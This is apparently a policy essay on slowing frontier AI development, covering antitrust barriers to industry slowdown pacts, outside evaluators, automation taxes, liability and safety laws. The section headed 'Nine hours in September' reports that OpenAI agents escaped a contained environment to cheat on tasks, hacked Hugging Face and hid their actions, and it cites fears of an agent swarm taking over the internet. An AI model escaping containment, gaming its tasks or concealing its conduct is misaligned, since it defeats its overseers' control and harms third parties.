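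Anthropic gave up a rule that, at least on paper, would have stopped it automatically. In return, outsiders get more information about its plans and its models' risks. The new condition about leading the race fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader that is far ahead can reduce the danger by pausing. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is the leader and whether the risk is significant.

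Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that one company's example can improve the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for an inexpensive practice, such as publishing a report, but less so for a long delay, because losing customers could hurt a company far more than gaining recruits would help it.

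Many people inside the companies doubted that any of them would slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

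### Nine hours in September

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents had broken out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, and they hid what they were doing, as Martin explains in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. In September, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

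In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

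Amodei asked for slower improvement, not a halt to training, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
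3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. But he thought an extra year or two of work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other AI leaders responded to the essay. An hour after it appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Ninety minutes later, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that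 the essay's direction was correct but the details needed to be worked out. None of these replies specified how much slower AI should develop.

Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. On 14 September, he added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

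Part of that work concerned a standards body for the industry. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the discussions began before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private US body that oversees brokers and investment firms. A federal agency supervises that body and approves its rules. The AI companies, by contrast, plan to launch their own body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

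### A shared measure without a shared limit

On 29 September, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. These measures might make development safer, but they don't limit its speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

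The companies have made more progress on measurement. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) describes metrics that Anthropic had already set out. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on measuring that speed but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Companies need a shared measure to tell whether their rivals have slowed down, but reporting its speed accurately does not commit a company to reducing it.

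On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, Parekh notes.

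Suppose a developer produces a better model every 90 days and uses each one to help build the next. If all work stopped while the developer waited to use a new model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would double it to 180. In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. A 14-day wait therefore gives Anthropic some time to notice that a new model is dangerous, but probably does little to slow the company's progress.

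Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, according to Parekh. Martin had argued in September, before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the stock market gave companies a strong incentive not to slow down, and AI shares did fall that week. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

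### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals as illegal, such as fixing prices or limiting output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court might treat an agreement to slow improvement much like a limit on output because, although it sets no price, it gives customers a worse product for their money than competition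 would have.

A close precedent is a 1969 case in which the US Justice Department accused the country's largest carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce car pollution. The companies settled without admitting the accusation was true and accepted a court order prohibiting such agreements.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be hard to defend in court on safety grounds. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous. An agreement only on how to test models would be easier to defend, since courts usually accept safety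 standards that leave companies free to compete.

The companies' best defence may be that they never made an agreement. A company can lawfully slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. The companies can also together ask Congress for a speed limit, because the law protects joint lobbying.

The plaintiffs rely on what the executives said in public, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said he would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present both statements as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

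An agreement to slow down would normally include a speed or a date, but the public statements contain neither. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety, but not a joint delay. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and slower improvement makes the service worth $1 a month less to each. Their loss would be $120 million a year, and triple damages would come to $360 million. But it would be hard to prove what the companies would otherwise have released.

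An antitrust waiver would give competitors legal permission to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. It would allow companies to agree on a slower pace but would not require them to. US law already offers some protection:

| Route | What companies gain | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter from the Justice Department** | The department says that it does not currently intend to sue | Customers can still sue |
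| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | Single instead of triple damages for joint research that they register | It generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research |
| **Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act** | A defence against antitrust claims | The government has to sponsor and supervise the agreement |
| **New exemption passed by Congress** | Protection from both government and private lawsuits, if Congress writes it that way | Congress has to agree to it |

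The lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That seems right for sharing test results or reporting incidents. It is less clear for agreements to limit speed, because speed is central to how the companies compete.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026,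 *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether the companies needed an exemption.

The companies therefore have no waiver, and a case like *Buist* can take years to reach a verdict. In the meantime, the risk of triple damages gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing speed, even if they can talk fairly freely about tests. Governments don't face this risk. When US states made some of Meta's limits on teenagers depend on its rivals, the states, not the companies, sought to bring everyone under the same rule.

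### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

Several critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

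The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times makes the same charge in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). It notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that the company was buying enormous amounts of computing power. One analyst it interviewed argues that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. If these cost $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half.

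A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of the AGI race, so a company's motive for supporting a slowdown is not enough to judge whether the slowdown is wise. Critics were right in September that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Its later six-week delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, though a company that is ahead loses little by waiting that long.

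A better test is which companies the rule slows down. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If a rule halves both speeds, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's advantage lasts longer. If the rule applies only to models more advanced than any that exist today, the follower can work at full speed until it reaches that threshold, by which time the leader's advantage has halved. An exemption for smaller developers would also spare them most of the cost of audits. Companies that wanted only to protect themselves would have little reason to accept either the threshold or the exemption.

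### Pressure from cheaper Chinese models

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big US companies are warning of danger just as these cheaper models erode their commercial advantage. Those companies are asking for rules, and they would benefit from any that kept such models out of the American market.

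The size of this threat is uncertain. Global Times cites a report that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. But customers usually reach the leading US models through an app or an online connection, so those models don't appear in download figures. If Chinese models become good substitutes, they will also weaken the suspicion that US companies want a slowdown in order to exploit their customers, because a group of companies can't charge much more for a stagnating product when people can download a similar one for free.

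An agreement among US companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, which is the more serious difficulty for safety. If US developers are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, Chinese developers catch up after 12 months. The US companies make six months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown gains them six months. If they slow to three-quarters of full speed instead, their lead lasts 24 months and they make 18 months' worth of progress, which again gains six months. Whatever speed they slow to, they can gain no more time than their original lead before they fall behind.

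Amodei accepts this limit and warns that going beyond it would create a serious risk to national security. But he also wants an extra year or two, which is more than a six-month lead could provide. He therefore supports both export controls on advanced chips, which might lengthen the lead, and talks with China. According to ABC News, he thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be among the hardest. The export controls and the talks may interfere with each other. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

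### Catching a company that cheats

Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. An agreement could provide that assurance only if each company could check whether the other was keeping to it.

Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a month while both keep to a slower pace. If one secretly races, it earns $16 million a month until its rival finds out, after which both race and earn $6 million a month each. If the rival finds out after one month, the cheat gains $6 million and then loses $44 million over the rest of the year. If the rival takes nine months, the cheat gains $54 million and loses only $12 million. Over a year, cheating pays if it stays hidden for about five months or more. The danger is greater if a few months of secret progress could put a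 company permanently ahead, because it would not need to fear its rival's response.

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so they can hide a lot for five months. That makes outside evaluators the most important part of Amodei's plan. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops would be much more likely to notice an undeclared training run than someone who saw only the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with some outside evaluators.

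Evaluators could also ease the legal problem. If rivals sent one another their training schedules to prove that they had slowed down, the plaintiffs in a case like *Buist* would have the documents they now lack. An evaluator could instead confirm, without sharing any company's plans, that each had kept to a published limit. This would not protect companies that had agreed on the limit among themselves. An evaluator that used one company's secrets to advise another could create the problem the Justice Department alleged in its case over RealPage's rent software.

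The evaluators would need to be independent of the companies they inspect, unlike the mortgage rating agencies or Boeing's in-house certifiers, because a company that can choose, pay and dismiss its evaluators has considerable power over them. The evaluators would also need something definite to check. At Anthropic, they could check whether staff had waited 14 days before putting a new model to work on its successor, but the companies have not yet agreed on a common limit that evaluators could check.

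## Taxes, liability, safety rules and changes of ownership

A company that holds back alone may lose business to its rivals, but a law can change what is profitable for all of them. Governments could tax automation, make developers pay for accidents, or set safety rules that every developer must follow. They could also change who owns AI companies and what those companies are for.

### What an automation tax would measure

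An automation tax raises what every firm pays to replace a worker with AI, so a firm that keeps its staff is at less of a disadvantage. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the right tax per automated task equals the sales that other firms lose when a task is automated. To collect the tax, a government would have to decide what counts as an automated task.

Layoff reports can miss work that AI does. If an insurer gives AI to its 100 claims handlers and they settle twice as many claims, AI may be doing half the work even though nobody has been laid off. A new insurer that never hired claims handlers would also have no layoffs to report. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could combine compulsory reports with payroll records and audits of what firms buy. The resulting estimate of automation need not be exact. In their model, the loss grows with the square of the over-automation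 gap, so a tax that closed only half the gap would remove three-quarters of the loss.

An alternative is to extend payroll tax to AI, though it is hard to say what an AI system's "pay" is. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that employers owe payroll tax only on human wages, so they save it when they replace staff. In the United States, an employer that replaces someone earning $60,000 saves about $4,600 a year in payroll tax as well as the wage.

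Other proposals would tax tokens, which AI companies already count to bill customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the bill, so a 10 per cent tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. The same sentence uses more tokens in some models and languages than in others, and a company could misreport the number. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that cloud providers check the count. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and auditors would look inside the model only as a last resort.

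*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects to a tax on each token because a token count measures the wrong thing and providers can redefine what counts as a token. A tax on a percentage of the customer's bill avoids the second problem, unless the company sells its AI in a subscription that includes other products. A flat tax per token could also lower the quality of the AI's work. When agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had to pay for each token, the ones that survived wrote out less of their reasoning and made more mistakes.

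Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, also wants to distinguish final services from productive investment. This would avoid discouraging investment, but it would also exempt AI that an insurer buys to replace its claims handlers. Such a tax could replace lost government revenue while doing almost nothing to reduce over-automation.

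### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to tax AI companies or take a share in them. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Roll Call, 2026) describe the main ones.

| Bill | What the government would take | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Tax and Work Protection Act** (Casar, August) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Jobs in housing, infrastructure and care |
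| **Make AI Work for Americans Act** (Kelly, September) | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Training, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits |
| **American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act** (Sanders, June) | Half of large AI companies' shares | Dividends for taxpayers, education, health care and housing |

The tax rates in Representative Greg Casar's bill would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. His *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues that the tax would help offset the tax break a company gets for automating a job. At the starting rates, it would offset very little. If AI that replaces a $60,000 worker costs $18,000 a year, a 3 per cent tax adds $540, far less than the $4,600 saved in payroll tax. In the layoff trap example, the same tax would cut automation from 66.5 to 65.6 per cent of tasks, though the firms would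 do best at 35 per cent.

The bill would probably do more through the jobs it pays for, because displaced workers who get those jobs would have money to spend again. It also covers open-weight models, which have no seller to tax, by taxing the companies that deploy them, but only those that do so to reduce workforce costs. Tax inspectors would then have to establish why a company employs fewer people. Osmonbekov describes another bill that would make large employers disclose AI-related layoffs, which might help, though the disclosures would not count jobs that firms never created.

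Mark Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks. In the layoff trap example, replacing that much income would close most of the over-automation gap, but workers unemployed for more than six months would lose that protection. A bill Ron Wyden introduced in October would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

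By late September, neither Kelly's nor Bernie Sanders's bill had a co-sponsor. But Faivre and Cen note that taxes have one political advantage. The Senate can pass them by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

There is little experience with taxing automation or AI. South Korea's so-called robot tax was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that this change could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, but it is meant to address strain on the grid rather than job losses.

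### Slower growth and work that moves abroad

The main objection is that taxes would slow AI down or drive it abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, makes this argument in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), saying he would rather decisions about AI were made in the United States than in China. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) accepts that governments may need new revenue but opposes taxing AI use, tokens, computing power or automation, because that would make AI more expensive to adopt. The higher cost is the purpose of the tax for people who believe firms automate too much, but it is a loss for everyone else, and the evidence of mass job losses is still weak.

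A country that taxed AI developers based on where they work would give them a reason to leave. It could avoid this by taxing AI based on where it is used, because a foreign developer would then owe the same amount, but businesses could still send the work abroad. For example, a US bank that had to pay a tax when AI answered its customers' calls could hire a foreign company that used the same AI untaxed.

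Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a border adjustment, like those in carbon policy, that would charge imports roughly what they would have owed under the domestic tax. This would be harder to apply to services provided by phone than to goods such as steel, because a tax office can't easily inspect how a foreign supplier divides its work between people and machines. Companies could also move their AI profits abroad by paying licence fees to a related company in a low-tax country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* therefore recommends taxing the value a company earns from AI within the country, backed by rules on what related companies may charge one another.

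### When a company can't pay for the damage

Liability also addresses externalities by making a company pay for harm to other people. But owners can't lose more than their company is worth, which can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion could spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The precaution would prevent $200 million of expected harm, four times its price, but it would save the owners only $20 million, so they would have no financial reason to buy it.

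*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large a penalty would stop two developers from deploying dangerous AI too early. A shared catastrophe that costs each developer D does not deter either of them, so the economist David Tan adds a private penalty P, which only the developer that deploys an unsafe AI pays. The developers wait as long as they should if:

P ≥ 2D

The penalty has to cover both developers' losses because neither loss deterred either developer from deploying. Suppose each developer's loss, D, is 100, deployment costs 10, the winner takes the whole prize, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. Without a penalty, each developer will deploy once a safe AI would be worth 20, but together they gain only if it would be worth at least 220. A penalty of 200 raises the threshold for deployment to 220. A penalty of 50 raises it to 70, which is still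 too low but much better than 20.

Nobody could collect the penalty after a global disaster, so Tan would make developers deposit the money beforehand. They would lose it if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. This is stricter than the formula, under which developers pay the penalty only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If a developer always lost the deposit for an uncertified release, a deposit of 100 would be enough in the example.

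Tan accepts that no company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin and thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that society could survive. The formula also counts only the two developers' losses, so including the public's would require an even larger deposit.

Sharing the value of a safe AI would also reduce the pressure to rush, because developers would have less to lose by coming second. In the example, they would wait long enough without any penalty if the loser received about 45 per cent of that value. Companies normally promise their rivals far less, and a winner with enough power might refuse to pay.

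### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance can provide more compensation than a company could pay on its own. It can also make developers more careful, because insurers can inspect them, charge them more or refuse to cover them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a fixed limit, even if it had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. US nuclear operators have worked under similar rules since 1957. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but an AI catastrophe might cost far more.

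Insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-checking instead of real precautions. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that hurt people other than a product's buyers, because buyers already punish faulty products. Trout recommends a narrow mandate that leads to one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally owned by those developers. They would then have good reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents.

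Victims also need to know whom to sue. Arbel and colleagues imagine asking an AI agent to speed up your home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which work with other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the system has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through registered companies with identifiable human owners, and that the law recognise only actions that carry the company's digital certificate. Such a company might have few assets, so it would still need insurance or a deposit.

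Even perfect liability rules would miss much of the systemic harm. A café that loses customers because nearby offices have replaced their staff with AI can't normally sue those offices, since automating a job isn't a legal wrong.

### What the new safety laws require

Safety rules are aimed at the premises that a careful company loses to a hasty one and that institutions act too late. The European Union, California and New York have passed the best-known rules. The table shows what these rules require of developers of the most powerful models.

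| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | In stages since February 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Main duties** | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
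| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European fine could reach $1.5 billion, while a Californian one would be $1 million. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes the company's promises enforceable. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have forced Anthropic to keep its promise to pause training.

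These laws barely cover systemic economic harm. SB 53 applies to catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, so a million lost jobs would not count. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include harm to "society as a whole", but the code of practice that helps developers comply concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

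The EU Act also bans some AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm, a ban that could apply to the worst companion chatbots. Its rules for high-risk uses cover software that selects job applicants, but not an employer's decision to stop hiring people. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

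Opponents say that separate state laws burden developers and slow innovation. Some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. The state laws are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents.

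### Companies with a purpose besides profit

Changing a company's legal form can require it to consider more than profit when it deploys AI. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a worker or neighbour harmed by the company cannot.

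Both companies have added further controls. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, would gain the power to choose most of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 per cent of the commercial arm and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would put its mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety.

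OpenAI's history shows how weak formal control can be. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not use it without risking the company.

A stock-market listing adds pressure from investors, and employees who own shares can immediately see how much a delay costs them. It also forces a company to publish more about its finances and risks. A listing can make a public benefit corporation easier to hold to account, because shareholders may need a smaller stake to sue over the balancing duty. They need 2 per cent of the shares in an unlisted company, but in a listed one they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2 per cent would cost $20 billion. But most people buy shares to make money, so few are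 likely to sue a company for giving too much weight to profit.

### Aiming for enough

O'Neill and colleagues propose changing the aim of the whole economy to "satisficing", which means meeting several separate needs adequately without pushing any to the extreme. In the content feed from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a satisficing designer might require a score of at least 4 on each of the four qualities, which the feed's limits allow, instead of maximising advertising revenue and engagement. This protects the neglected qualities only if someone can measure them, and the original designer could not.

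For whole countries, O'Neill and colleagues recommend a framework called the Doughnut, which sets a minimum for needs such as health and education and a maximum for environmental damage. They would govern AI as a global commons, a shared resource managed jointly by institutions at several levels, with citizens' assemblies helping to decide how to use it. The leading AI laboratories would become non-profits, and developers would prioritise specialised tools over agents that make decisions for people. Gains from AI would pay for guaranteed jobs in areas such as teaching and environmental repair, so people would have a purpose as well as an income.

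They would also limit the energy data centres use, or the computing power available for AI. A cap deals with the rebound effect better than efficiency does. A factory that halves its energy use per item can't then triple its output if that would exceed the limit. The EU has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. By 2024 those emissions had fallen by about half, although support for renewable energy also contributed.

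Advocates of growth would object that a cap on computing power would restrict trivial advertisements and searches for new medicines alike. A high energy price would at least let users decide which was worth more. The objection is stronger in poor countries, where people still need more income. O'Neill and colleagues criticise the pursuit of growth in wealthy countries, but a worldwide cap could also slow growth in poor ones. The objection is weaker against guaranteed jobs or non-profit laboratories, since neither requires the economy to stop growing.

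### Fewer firms or less concentrated power

Some of these measures would undermine others. Roll Call points out that both Kelly's and Sanders's plans rely on AI companies making high profits, which a strict cap on computing power would reduce. Sanders would also give the government voting shares in the companies it regulates. The government could use its votes to slow them down, but it would then lose dividends.

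The hardest conflict is over how many firms there should be. In most models of the AI race, having fewer developers reduces racing, and having fewer firms would also reduce automation in the layoff trap. But customers need several sellers to keep prices down, especially if AI agents set the prices. A country that relied on one AI company would also find it hard to regulate that company, which could cut off its service.

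These results concern different markets, so a government could allow a different number of firms in each. It could license a few developers of the most advanced models and require them to supply every business on equal terms. Many banks or insurers could then compete using the same models. This would protect customers from a monopoly in banking, but the developers would still have great power over the government, and an error in one model could affect every bank at once. An insurer that covered all the developers, as Trout proposes, would also hold considerable power.

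A common speed limit avoids much of this conflict. In Gan's illustrative model, three laboratories under a common rule are less likely to cause a catastrophe than two racing each other. The difference is large if the rule can delay them for as long as necessary, and small if it can delay them by at most a year. The rule would preserve some choice of supplier, but it would need a regulator able to inspect all three laboratories and strong enough to refuse their requests for exceptions.
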